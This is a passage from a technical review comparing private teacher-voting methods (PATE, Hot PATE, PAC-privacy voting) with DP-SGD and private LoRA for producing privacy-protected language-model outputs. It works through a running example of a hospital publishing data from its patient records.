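$$\Pr[y_i=y_k]=\frac{\sum_j\min\{p^{(i)}_j,p^{(k)}_j\}}{\sum_j\max\{p^{(i)}_j,p^{(k)}_j\}}=\frac{1-\mathrm{TV}}{1+\mathrm{TV}},$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. The two teachers above agree 82% of the time, compared with 41% if they sampled independently. Teachers with identical probabilities always agree, however many good options there are. Ten equally good openings then bring all 8,526 votes to one of them, chosen at random, instead of 853 to each.

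The privacy proof barely changes. The random numbers don't depend on the records, and for any fixed set of them, changing one record changes one teacher's probabilities and so at most one vote. GNMax, the threshold test and the accounting therefore apply without modification.

### Which tokens get through

Sharing random numbers also helps distinguish a word that many teachers consider possible from one that only a few teachers expect. Suppose all 8,526 teachers give the word "outpatient" a probability of 1%. Suppose also that 85 teachers, whose records mention a particular village, are certain that its name comes next, while no other teacher considers it. Both tokens have an average probability of 1%, and under independent sampling both get about 85 votes per query. If the teachers share their random numbers and otherwise have similar probabilities, "outpatient" gets nearly all the votes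 in about one query in a hundred and few or none in the rest. The village name never gets more than 85. A threshold of several hundred votes therefore lets "outpatient" through about 1% of the time and blocks the village name.

Cohen and colleagues turn this into a definition. A method preserves diversity at scale m if it meets two conditions for every token j:

- **Transfer.** If at least m teachers give the token a probability of q or more, the method outputs it with probability at least β·(c/n)·q, where c is the number of such teachers and β is a constant.
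- **Relevance.** The method never outputs the token with a probability above γ times its average probability across the teachers, where γ is another constant.

The first condition holds however small q is, so rare wordings can still be output if enough teachers share them. The proof gives β = 0.17 for a simple version that outputs tokens in proportion to their votes and ignores any with fewer than m/2 votes. Its main step shows that if c teachers give a token a probability of at least q, the token gets at least c/2 votes with probability at least 0.34q, because one small random number u_j can make many of those teachers vote for it at once. The method then outputs the token with probability equal to its share of the votes, which is at least c/(2n), so the overall probability is at least 0.17·(c/n)·q.

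For a version with differential privacy, m is 4·log(1/δ)/ε. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for one token, m is about 460 teachers, whether the hospital has 500 or 8,526. The constants are loose, so the guarantee allows a common wording to appear at a small fraction of its natural rate. But no useful guarantee of this kind is possible without shared random numbers, because two independent votes almost never coincide if all the teachers spread their probability evenly over far more than n² tokens.

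Shared randomness cannot and should not make the teachers agree when they have learned different information. If the prompt asked for a patient's identity number, each teacher would generate a different one, no token would get enough votes, and the method would return nothing. The hospital could then try again with new random numbers, use the public model for that token, or rewrite the instruction so that it does not ask for identifying details.

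### Two tests of Hot PATE

In the first test, the private data were about 10,000 instructions from Dolly, a public dataset for training chat models. Cohen and colleagues built 512 teachers from Llama-3.1-8B, each with ten instructions in its prompt, and had them write a new instruction. At several points in the generated text, the researchers drew 1,000 sets of votes with shared random numbers and 1,000 with independent sampling.

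At a threshold of 256 votes (half the teachers), the shared method still passed on many different tokens, which together held a large part of the total probability. The independent method passed on one token at the start of the text. After the words "What does the word 'ch", it passed on nothing at any threshold above about 87 votes. Under the shared method, the leading token typically had at least 60% of the votes and led the runner-up by more than 40% of the teachers. With independent votes, the leader often had less than 20%. Retrying helped only the shared method, whose highest vote count in ten tries was above 90%.

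A lead of that size greatly reduces the privacy loss under data-dependent analysis. If every vote among the hospital's 8,526 teachers split 60% to 20%, noise with σ = 500 would change the winner in fewer than one in a million votes. The 50,000 tokens from before would then have ε = 0.05 instead of the worst-case 3.2, not counting the noise needed to publish that figure safely.

The second test used a made-up fact so that the model could not already know the answer. Each of 10,000 prompts told Llama-3-8B that a named inhabitant of "planet Z" eats certain three-digit numbers for breakfast, and asked for an example. All the prompts shared a list of 20 or 100 numbers, and each added one private number. The researchers measured coverage, the share of all votes that went to numbers above the threshold.

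| Shared list | Threshold | Coverage, shared randomness | Coverage, independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 numbers | 4,000 votes | 40% | none |
| 100 numbers | 2,000 votes | 20% | none |
| 100 numbers | 250 votes | above 20% | about 20% |

With independent votes, no number got more than about 1,400 votes for the short list or 300 for the long one, so higher thresholds blocked every answer. About a quarter of the model's answers were numbers outside the list, apparently because it had inferred that other numbers were edible too. Cohen and colleagues count this as knowledge to pass on, since they aim to reproduce the teachers' output.

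Both tests used Cohen and colleagues' proxy for ε, the vote threshold, instead of measuring ε itself. By this proxy, reaching 20% coverage at 2,000 votes instead of 250 cuts the ε of each token by a factor of eight. The comparison between the two ways of voting is convincing, but it doesn't establish the ε of a complete synthetic dataset, and neither test included training a model on the output.

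Hot PATE is also harder to use with commercial models, because it needs either the full token probabilities or an interface that accepts the shared random numbers. Amin and colleagues found that OpenAI's interface once returned the probabilities of the 100 most likely tokens, but only five by 2024. A publisher can avoid the problem by using an open model, or can estimate the probabilities by sampling repeatedly from the same prompt, which adds computation but no privacy loss.

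### Noise set by disagreement

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani published a different solution in September 2026. Their 128 adapters, trained on overlapping halves of 2,064 records, write text under PAC privacy. The secret is which of the 128 halves is the "real" one. The system draws it once at random and then writes each token as follows:

1. The public model nominates its 200 likeliest tokens, and all 128 adapters vote among them with shared random numbers.
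2. The system measures how much the votes differ, giving more weight to the halves that an observer would by now consider more likely to be the real one.
3. It adds Gaussian noise, scaled to that disagreement, to the vote of the real half's adapter, and releases the token with the highest result.
4. It updates its estimate of what an observer could believe, and uses that for the next token.

The voting rule is equivalent to Hot PATE's. The logarithm of p_j/u_j is log p_j plus a random term, which Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani draw directly. The rule also fixed the repetition they had seen when models always picked the most likely word. At 256 tokens, their measure of repeated phrases fell from 0.83 to 0.05, almost the same as for human text.

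If all the adapters agree, as they did at about 83% of positions, the token reveals nothing about which half is real and needs no noise. Where they disagree, the noise can be very large, yet cutting the privacy budget by a factor of 2²⁸ hardly changed accuracy. At the disputed positions where at least one adapter had the right word, the majority was right only about half the time, so replacing its choice at random barely lowered accuracy. Next-word accuracy with sampling was 30.6%, compared with 25.6% for the public model and 31.5% for a model trained on all the records without privacy protection.

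The proof limits the mutual information between the secret and the text, which is how much reading the text reduces uncertainty about which half is real. At the strictest setting, an attacker who has read a million tokens can correctly judge whether a given record was in the real half at most 51.08% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani compared this with PMixED, a differentially private method from *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (Flemings, 2024). PMixED pulls each teacher's probabilities towards those of a public model before averaging them. With both methods set to the same limit on membership inference, PAC privacy kept 98% of the accuracy that the private data had added, while PMixED kept at most 56% after 100 tokens and 3% after a million. The small corpus limited PMixED's performance because it allowed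 at most 32 teachers, compared with 80 in the published version.

More seriously, the two guarantees protect different things, even when their limits on membership inference match. PAC privacy, unlike differential privacy, relies on the attacker's uncertainty about a random draw. Someone who learned from another source whether ten particular patients were in the real half could usually work out which of the 128 halves it was, and therefore who else was in it, without reading any generated text.

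The proof also assumes that the attacker knows the full list of 2,064 records, and its guarantee hides only which half was real. This would not keep the diagnoses of the hospital's patients private, because being on the list reveals that a patient has diabetes.

The generated text can also contain private material. In one experiment, the researchers made every adapter whose half of the data included a planted string reproduce it perfectly. At a moderate privacy setting, the system wrote the string about half the time whether or not it was in the real half, so an attacker could read the string but learned nothing about whether it was in that half. The adapters did not memorise planted strings unless forced to, so ordinary records may be safer than this suggests, but the proof does not guarantee this.

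Differential privacy makes a model very unlikely to write a string that only one record contains. In their work on SeqPATE, Tian and colleagues argue that a model trained without the record would almost never write the string, and that ε and δ limit how much the record can raise that probability. In Hot PATE, a surname that appears in only one patient's record gets at most one teacher's vote.

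## Comparison with training the student under differential privacy

Every method so far adds noise to what the teachers release, and the student never sees a private record. DP-SGD trains the student directly on the private records and adds the noise during training. It needs no teachers and no public inputs, so a hospital that can get an equally good model with DP-SGD has little reason to use teacher voting.

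### How DP-SGD works

Ordinary training takes a small batch of records and calculates the gradient, the direction in which changing the model's weights would reduce its errors on them fastest. It then moves the weights a little way in that direction and repeats this thousands of times. One unusual patient can produce a very large gradient, so nothing limits how far that patient moves the weights. DP-SGD limits each record's effect and then hides it under noise. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning*, give the standard version, in which each step runs as follows:

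1. Draw a random batch, in which every record has the same small chance of taking part.
2. Calculate the gradient g_i for each record separately. If it is longer than a limit C, shrink it to length C.
3. Add up the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
4. Divide by the expected batch size L and move the weights θ by that amount times the learning rate η.

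In symbols,

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{\eta}{L}\left(\sum_i\frac{g_i}{\max(1,\lVert g_i\rVert/C)}+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right).$$

Adding or removing one record changes the sum by at most C. If every record took part in every step, each step would have the same RDP privacy loss as a single noisy count, λ/(2σ²). Random batches make this loss much smaller, because a record is absent from most steps and the attacker does not know which ones.

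Suppose the hospital trains on its 34,104 records for 1,000 steps (ten passes over the data) with σ = 2, and each record has a 1% chance of being in each batch (about 341 records per batch). The total privacy loss is ε = 0.86 at δ = 10⁻⁵. If every step used every record with the same σ, ε would be about 200. Four times as many steps would raise ε from 0.86 to 1.7, so ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps.

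These figures depend only on the batch size, the noise and the number of steps, so the hospital can promise a patient ε = 0.86 before training starts. It can also publish the number as it is, whereas PATE's data-dependent ε needs extra noise before publication. The standard proof covers an attacker who sees the model after every step. Bao and Bindschaedler describe tighter proofs for an attacker who sees only the final model, but these assume a simpler error surface than a language model has.

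DP-SGD is slow because it computes a separate gradient for every record. According to Bao and Bindschaedler, one pass over the data takes 10 to 30 times as long as usual, although newer techniques that compute the gradients' lengths without storing the gradients come close to normal speed. The noise also makes results vary more. Bao and Bindschaedler trained one image classifier with 500 different random seeds, and in one comparison the best and worst runs were 5.57 points apart with DP-SGD and 3.61 without it. A lead of a point or two in a single run is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

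### Private LoRA and private soft prompts

The noise goes into every coordinate, so its length grows with the square root of the number of trained parameters. In the hospital's example, the sum of the clipped gradients has length at most 341C. The noise has a length of about 22,000C if the hospital trains all 125 million weights of RoBERTa base, 2,200C for a LoRA adapter with 1.2 million, and 96C for a soft prompt with 2,306. A soft prompt is a short series of learned vectors placed before the input, like the words of an ordinary prompt. A prefix adds such vectors at every layer.

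The smallest form doesn't always perform best, although this suggests it should. Duan and colleagues, who introduced private soft prompts in the same 2023 paper as PromptPATE, compared the four forms on RoBERTa at ε = 8 and δ = 1/N for N records. The tasks are to judge the sentiment of film reviews (sst2), whether a sentence answers a question (qnli), whether two questions mean the same (qqp) and whether one sentence follows from another (mnli). The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the same form's accuracy without privacy in brackets.

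| Task | Soft prompt (under 10,000 parameters) | Prefix (under 100,000) | LoRA (1.2 million) | All weights (125 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sst2 | 92.3 (95.6) | 92.0 (96.3) | 93.0 (96.6) | 85.9 (96.4) |
| qnli | 84.1 (89.5) | 87.2 (94.8) | 88.6 (94.7) | 84.8 (94.7) |
| qqp | 81.5 (86.6) | 82.6 (91.4) | 86.3 (92.2) | 86.2 (92.2) |
| mnli | 75.2 (82.5) | 80.6 (90.3) | 82.9 (90.2) | 83.3 (90.2) |

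LoRA was the best or within half a point of the best on every task. On mnli, the hardest task, training all the weights beat the soft prompt by eight points, even though it adds a far longer noise vector. Most of that noise points in directions unrelated to the task, and a soft prompt has too few parameters to learn a hard task. Hanke and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for private soft prompts on Mpqa, a sentiment task, but no combination learned anything, and accuracy stayed at 50%.

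Some newer methods avoid gradients. They shift the weights slightly in a random direction and then in the opposite one, measure how much the error on each record changes, and clip and add noise to that single number. The noise therefore doesn't grow with the size of the model, and each step needs only two forward passes. Ertan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *PACZERO* that such methods still lose a lot of accuracy at small ε. Their version replaces differential privacy with PAC privacy, so it hides only which half of a known list of records the training used.

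A hospital could also use LoRA without noise. In *Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Das, Kolling and colleagues (2025) measured how well fine-tuned models recall sensitive words such as phone numbers, and found ordinary LoRA almost on a par with DP-SGD. This result applies to particular measurements on particular data, and does not limit what a different attack could extract.

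### What each route needs and what it produces

DP-SGD needs access to the model's weights and gradients, so it does not work on a commercial model that only returns answers. It also needs enough memory to train the model. Hanke and colleagues could not run some private training on models of seven billion parameters or more because their DP-SGD software was incompatible with the compression that made such models fit on their hardware. Voting works with a model that only returns answers, but it needs public inputs.

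Both methods can produce a labelled dataset to publish. Voting produces one directly, and anyone can read it, correct it and use it with any model, including future ones. DP-SGD produces weights, and an adapter for one base model is useless with another. However, the trained model can label public data, and because this is post-processing, the labels have the same privacy guarantee as the model. If the hospital trains a readmission classifier with DP-SGD, it can use the classifier to label as many public case descriptions as it likes and publish them all at ε = 0.86.

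Voting cannot match this, since every label adds to ε. With 250 teachers and σ = 40, the worst-case ε reaches 0.86 after about 25 labels. Data-dependent analysis allows many more labels when the votes have a clear majority, but not when they are contested. With 8,526 prompted teachers and σ = 1,364, the worst-case ε reaches 0.86 only after about 29,000 labels. A hospital with an ensemble this large would run out of money before it used up its privacy budget, because at the earlier price of $1 per million tokens each label costs about $17, and 29,000 labels would cost about half a million dollars.

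This arithmetic does not account for how accurate the labels are. A classifier trained with DP-SGD labels every input, including those poorly covered by its training data, and the noise added in training affects all its answers. In a large ensemble, noise rarely overturns a clear majority vote among the teachers.

### Hanke and colleagues' experiments

Hanke and colleagues make the most direct comparison for language models, testing four private prompting methods for closed models against private training of open ones. Their main result uses film reviews at ε = 8. DP-ICL, which splits the private records among several prompts and takes a noisy vote on each user's query without training a student, scored 95.9% with GPT-4 Turbo. Private LoRA on Llama3-8B, a far smaller model, scored 96.0%. With 872 test reviews, the standard error is about 0.7 points, so the two are tied.

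DP-ICL cost $138 for 10,000 queries because every query goes to all the prompts, while LoRA cost $27.60 to train and $0.78 for the same queries. LoRA's ε stays at 8 for any number of queries, but the settings for DP-ICL list 872 queries, the size of the test set, so its ε of 8 appears to cover only those. For the 10,000 queries in the cost estimate, the same noise would give DP-ICL an ε of about 36 under worst-case accounting.

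The paper's cleanest results on generated text are those that use the same base model for both methods. The paper compares PromptPATEGen, the extension of PromptPATE in which teachers vote on keywords, with private LoRA at ε = 8. The tasks are to name the director (MIT-D) or genre (MIT-G) of a film from a sentence, and to summarise chat dialogues (SAMSum), with summaries scored from 0 to 100 by overlap with a human summary.

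| Task | PromptPATEGen, Vicuna 7B | LoRA, Vicuna 7B | PromptPATEGen, OpenLLaMA 13B | LoRA, OpenLLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-D | 74.1 | 95.0 | 70.9 | 94.0 |
| MIT-G | 41.7 | 74.4 | 33.4 | 76.4 |
| SAMSum | 32.8 | 40.2 | 34.2 | 40.1 |

LoRA scored higher than PromptPATEGen every time, by about 20 to 43 points on the film tasks. Part of that gap comes from strict scoring. Hanke and colleagues found that PromptPATEGen wrote "sci-fi" where the reference answer was "sci fi", or gave one name where the reference had the director's full name. A model trained on 1,561 examples learns such conventions, but a prompt with four examples often doesn't convey them. The conventions matter if the answer goes into a database that expects exact strings, but not if a doctor reads it. The gap was smaller in summarising, which the base model can already do.

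For classification, Hanke and colleagues report one private result for PromptPATE on each model, at an ε below 0.3, because PromptPATE's accuracy levels off there. They report results for private LoRA on Vicuna 7B at several values of ε.

| Method | ε | sst2 | trec | Mpqa | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Davinci, instruction only | 0 | 92.4 | 51.8 | 84.5 | 76.4 |
| PromptPATE, GPT-3 Babbage | below 0.3 | 88.8 | 52.8 | 79.0 | 58.0 |
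| PromptPATE, Claude | below 0.3 | 95.7 | 79.3 | 92.1 | 71.0 |
| "PromptPATE", GPT-3 Babbage | no limit | 93.8 | 58.7 | 83.0 | 64.3 |
| LoRA, Vicuna 7B | 0.3 | 91.9 | 87.6 | 64.4 | 73.6 |
| LoRA, Vicuna 7B | 1 | 93.5 | 93.8 | 82.1 | 78.1 |
| LoRA, Vicuna 7B | 3 | 94.4 | 96.2 | 87.6 | 79.6 |
| LoRA, Vicuna 7B | 8 | 95.3 | 97.4 | 88.4 | 82.0 |

The row with no limit on ε best shows why PromptPATE lost. For sst2 and trec, its figures are Duan and colleagues' results for the best unprotected prompt with one private example, so neither voting nor noise affected them. Babbage averaged 75.0% across the four tasks, whereas private LoRA at ε = 8 averaged 89.3% on RoBERTa Large, which is about a quarter of Babbage's size. PromptPATE's deficit comes mostly from prompting a weak model with one example. On trec, a prompt with one question cannot show the model all six question types, while LoRA learns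 from more than 5,000 questions.

A weakness in the design is that the PromptPATE student is a prompt with one or two examples. Hanke and colleagues did not train a model on the full set of released labels, though a publisher of a dataset would want to know how well that works. Training on all the labels would hardly have helped on trec with Babbage, where the noiseless vote was right only 57.6% of the time, but it might have helped with stronger teachers.

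### Whether the comparison is like for like

The LoRA rows at ε = 0.3 and the PromptPATE rows have almost the same ε, but the guarantees differ. LoRA's ε holds for any dataset, whereas PromptPATE's holds only for the votes its teachers cast. The worst-case ε for PromptPATE's threshold test on film reviews is about 370. On a strict reading, PromptPATE therefore has no proven result at ε = 0.3 to compare with LoRA's.

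Two smaller differences favour PATE. Hanke and colleagues set δ to 1/N for private training, about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ on trec, while the PromptPATE result on that task uses 10⁻⁶. At the stricter δ, LoRA's ε of 0.3 would be about 0.38. Hanke and colleagues also treat datasets as neighbours if they differ by one added or removed record. An ε calculated this way can double if neighbours differ by one replaced record instead, as Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2023) explain in *DPMLBench*. In DP-SGD, replacing a record can change the sum of the gradients by 2C instead of C. In PATE, it still changes only one teacher and so moves at most one vote. The worst-case formula already allows for that, so PATE's ε also holds under replacement.

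The accuracies also need to be read with caution. The LoRA figures at ε = 8 in the table are slightly higher than the three-run averages in the main results (95.3% against 94.8% on sst2), so they may be the best runs. The private prompts came from settings that did best on the test set. Neither route's ε covers the search for good settings on private data, a common omission in this literature.

The biggest difference is in the base models. Vicuna 7B, Babbage and Claude start with very different abilities, and at a small ε the result depends mostly on that ability.

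### Where voting did better

On Mpqa, PromptPATE with Babbage beat private LoRA until ε reached about 0.6. With Claude, it beat LoRA at every ε in the table, including 8, and on film reviews it did at least as well at every ε. At ε = 0.3, LoRA scored 64.4% on Mpqa, not far above guessing between two classes and 20 points below GPT-3 Davinci's score with an instruction alone.

So voting compares best with private training when the base model can already nearly do the task. A prompted teacher keeps that ability however small ε is, while an adapter may never reach it if the noise hides too much of the signal. But a base model that good also weakens the case for using private records at all. On film reviews, Claude scored 92.7% in 2023 with no examples, already above LoRA's 91.9% at ε = 0.3. Much of Claude's lead in the table therefore comes from its being a stronger model, and a hospital could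 get that part of the lead at ε = 0, without using its records.

Voting also did relatively well where the score does not depend on exact wording. DP-ICL and private LoRA both answered questions about scanned documents using OpenLLaMA 13B at ε = 8. DP-ICL scored higher on BLEU, which counts matching phrases (23.9 against 22.2), slightly lower on matching words (60.7 against 63.1), and much lower on matching characters (52.5 against 70.7). It cost $641, against $368 for private LoRA.

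TabPATE's results on small tables and the digit experiments with few images of an 8 suggest that small datasets and rare classes belong on this list too. DP-SGD needs many records for the signal to outweigh its noise. With 1,000 records instead of 34,104, the hospital could keep the same 1% sampling rate and the same ε, but each batch would hold about ten patients, and the noise would be 34 times larger relative to the signal. Noise also does more harm to a vote among few teachers, but a prompted teacher can work from one record.

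### Who sees the records

The company that hosts a closed model sees the private records in the teachers' prompts, and ε does not cover this exposure. Hanke and colleagues point out that the company later also receives the private queries that people send to the finished student. They find that PromptPATE, DP-ICL and the standard form of Tang and colleagues' method all expose both the records and the queries to the company. A hospital may break the law if it sends 34,104 patients' records to a model provider without a contract that allows it.

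One of the four methods, DP-OPT, reduces the exposure by writing a private prompt on a local open model and sending only that prompt to the closed one. It still exposes the queries, and at higher ε its prompts may contain text close to the private records. Encrypting the queries would solve both problems, but Hanke and colleagues judged in 2024 that encryption was too immature for models as large as the closed ones.

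A simple answer to this objection is to run the teachers on a local open model, as Hanke and colleagues did themselves for PromptPATEGen. PATE teachers label only public inputs, so there are no private queries at that stage. If the hospital then trains a local student on the labels, later queries also stay within the hospital. The objection concerns who hosts the model, and it applies to any method that puts records into someone else's model.

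Hanke and colleagues reasonably counter that a hospital that can run a capable open model can usually train an adapter for it too, and in their tests the adapter was more accurate. Once the teachers are local, voting loses its main practical advantage, access to models that only their developers can train. Its remaining advantages are smaller. It gives the stronger guarantee under replacement, and it lets the hospital use a model that it can run but that is too large for it to train.

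The cost argument is weaker than the paper suggests. At May 2024 prices, private LoRA on Vicuna 7B cost $14.58 including 10,000 queries, compared with $11.44 for PromptPATE on Babbage and $53.60 on Claude. The training estimate covers only the training itself, and a search over 50 combinations of settings would multiply it.

### Benchmarks on images

Independent benchmarks comparing PATE with DP-SGD mostly use images. Wei and colleagues tested twelve private methods on four image datasets and four types of network, with ε from 0.2 to 1,000. PATE was less accurate than DP-SGD in most settings. With a small network on handwritten digits at ε = 4, DP-SGD reduced accuracy by 7.5% and PATE reduced it by 33.4%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, PATE was little better than guessing among ten classes even at ε = 100, while DP-SGD reached 60.7% accuracy.

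These results are hard to reconcile with the 98.0% that Papernot and colleagues reported in 2016 for digits at ε = 2.04, but the set-up explains much of the difference. Wei and colleagues fixed ε in advance and calculated the noise from it, so they had to fix the number of queries and switch off the test that withholds contested answers. This probably also rules out the data-dependent analysis. They also split each dataset into four parts to leave data for their attacks, so every teacher had fewer images. PATE is much weaker without its filter and that analysis, and teachers trained from scratch on little data differ from prompts to a pretrained model. The benchmark still suggests that PATE needs more careful tuning than DP-SGD. Models trained by either method leaked almost nothing when attacked.

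Bao and Bindschaedler tried to replicate eleven improvements to DP-SGD. They reproduced the published results of all eleven, but only seven fully delivered the same gains on other datasets or networks. They did not re-run any version of PATE, so their study provides no direct evidence about which approach is better. It is still a reason for caution about advantages measured only by a method's inventors, including most of those reported for PATE.

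Their survey lists published scores on CIFAR-10. A variant of PATE that replaces the teachers with the private images most similar to each query reached 70.8% at ε = 2.92, using unlabelled CIFAR-10 images as public inputs. Two versions of DP-SGD without public data reached 69.3% and 68.3% at ε = 3. DP-SGD on a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large public dataset, reached 96.7% at ε = 1. Pretraining on good public data made far more difference than the choice between PATE and DP-SGD. Language models have this advantage whichever method the hospital uses.

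### Combining the two

DP-SGD can also produce data for others to use. DistilDP (Flemings and Annavaram, 2024) trains a large language model on the private text with DP-SGD, uses that model to generate a synthetic corpus, and then trains a small model on the corpus by ordinary training. By post-processing, the corpus and the small model have the same ε as the large model. An earlier method, DPKD, instead applies DP-SGD to both models and divides the privacy budget between them.

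*DP-OPD* (Khadem, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) trains only the small model privately. The small model continues the opening of a private text, and a frozen large model computes its own probabilities for each next word. DP-SGD then moves the small model's probabilities towards those of the large model. The aim is to correct the small model on text it would actually produce, where the noise from private training would otherwise cause one mistake to lead to the next.

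They compared the methods with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) as the teacher and DistilGPT-2 (82 million) as the student, at ε = 2 and δ = 1/N. The table gives perplexity on new text, where lower is better.

| Method | Business reviews (Yelp) | Patent abstracts (BigPatent) |
|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD on the student, no teacher | 48.12 | 41.80 |
| DPKD | 46.16 | 41.20 |
| DistilDP | 44.15 | 32.43 |
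| DP-OPD | 41.68 | 30.63 |

The rows use the same models, ε and data, which is not true of most comparisons in this field. But Khadem and colleagues copied the first three rows from the DistilDP paper instead of running those methods themselves. Their lead on patents also depends on one setting, which determines how the student's probabilities should match the teacher's. They tried five values, and only one beat DistilDP. The other four gave perplexities from 32.63 to 34.31. They measured all five on the test set, so the best result, 30.63, is somewhat optimistic. They also name a different setting as their best.

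GPT-2 Large itself reached 26.84 on reviews and 21.91 on patents after private training at ε = 1. A publisher who can release the large model is therefore better off doing so, because compressing it reduced performance more than halving ε did.

The privacy proof for DP-OPD requires a teacher that was not trained on the private records. Clipping limits a record's effect on its own gradient, but if the teacher had been trained on that record, the record would also influence the targets for every other record, and nothing would limit that influence. PATE is designed for teachers that did learn from the private records.

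For a hospital that wants to publish a dataset, DistilDP is the closest alternative to voting. It produces text and labels together, needs no public inputs, and can produce any amount of data. Ponomareva and colleagues conclude that private fine-tuning gives the best synthetic text when there are enough data and computing power. They present methods that add noise only during generation, such as Amin and colleagues', as a way to avoid demanding changes to training. The Yelp experiment had enough data, with 1.9 million reviews. DistilDP starts each text with a tag, such as the type of business and the number of stars, and treats these tags as public. A hospital's tags would be diagnoses, whose frequencies are sensitive, so the hospital would have to add noise to their counts and include the privacy loss in ε.

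### Choosing between the routes

DP-SGD is the better choice when the hospital can train an open model on its own machines and has many thousands of records, especially if the answer depends on patterns that don't show up in any small group of records. Predicting readmission is probably such a task. DP-SGD is also better when other hospitals need tens of thousands of labels or an unlimited service, or when the hospital has to promise patients a fixed ε in advance. Private LoRA is the natural starting point, and a soft prompt is suitable only for easy tasks.

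Voting is preferable when the hospital can query the best model for the task but not train it, provided that the host may see the records or the model runs locally. It also suits a holder that has few records and a base model that can already do most of the task, and that needs only a few hundred labels, which people can check by hand and use with any model. Voting requires public inputs that resemble the real cases. Its guarantee is firmest with thousands of teachers, because the worst-case formula then gives a small ε however the teachers vote.

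In either case, the hospital should first measure how well the model performs without any private data. If it builds both versions and uses its patients' records to choose between them, it should count that choice towards ε. It could instead compare them on a small set of cases from patients who agreed to their use, which would not add to ε.
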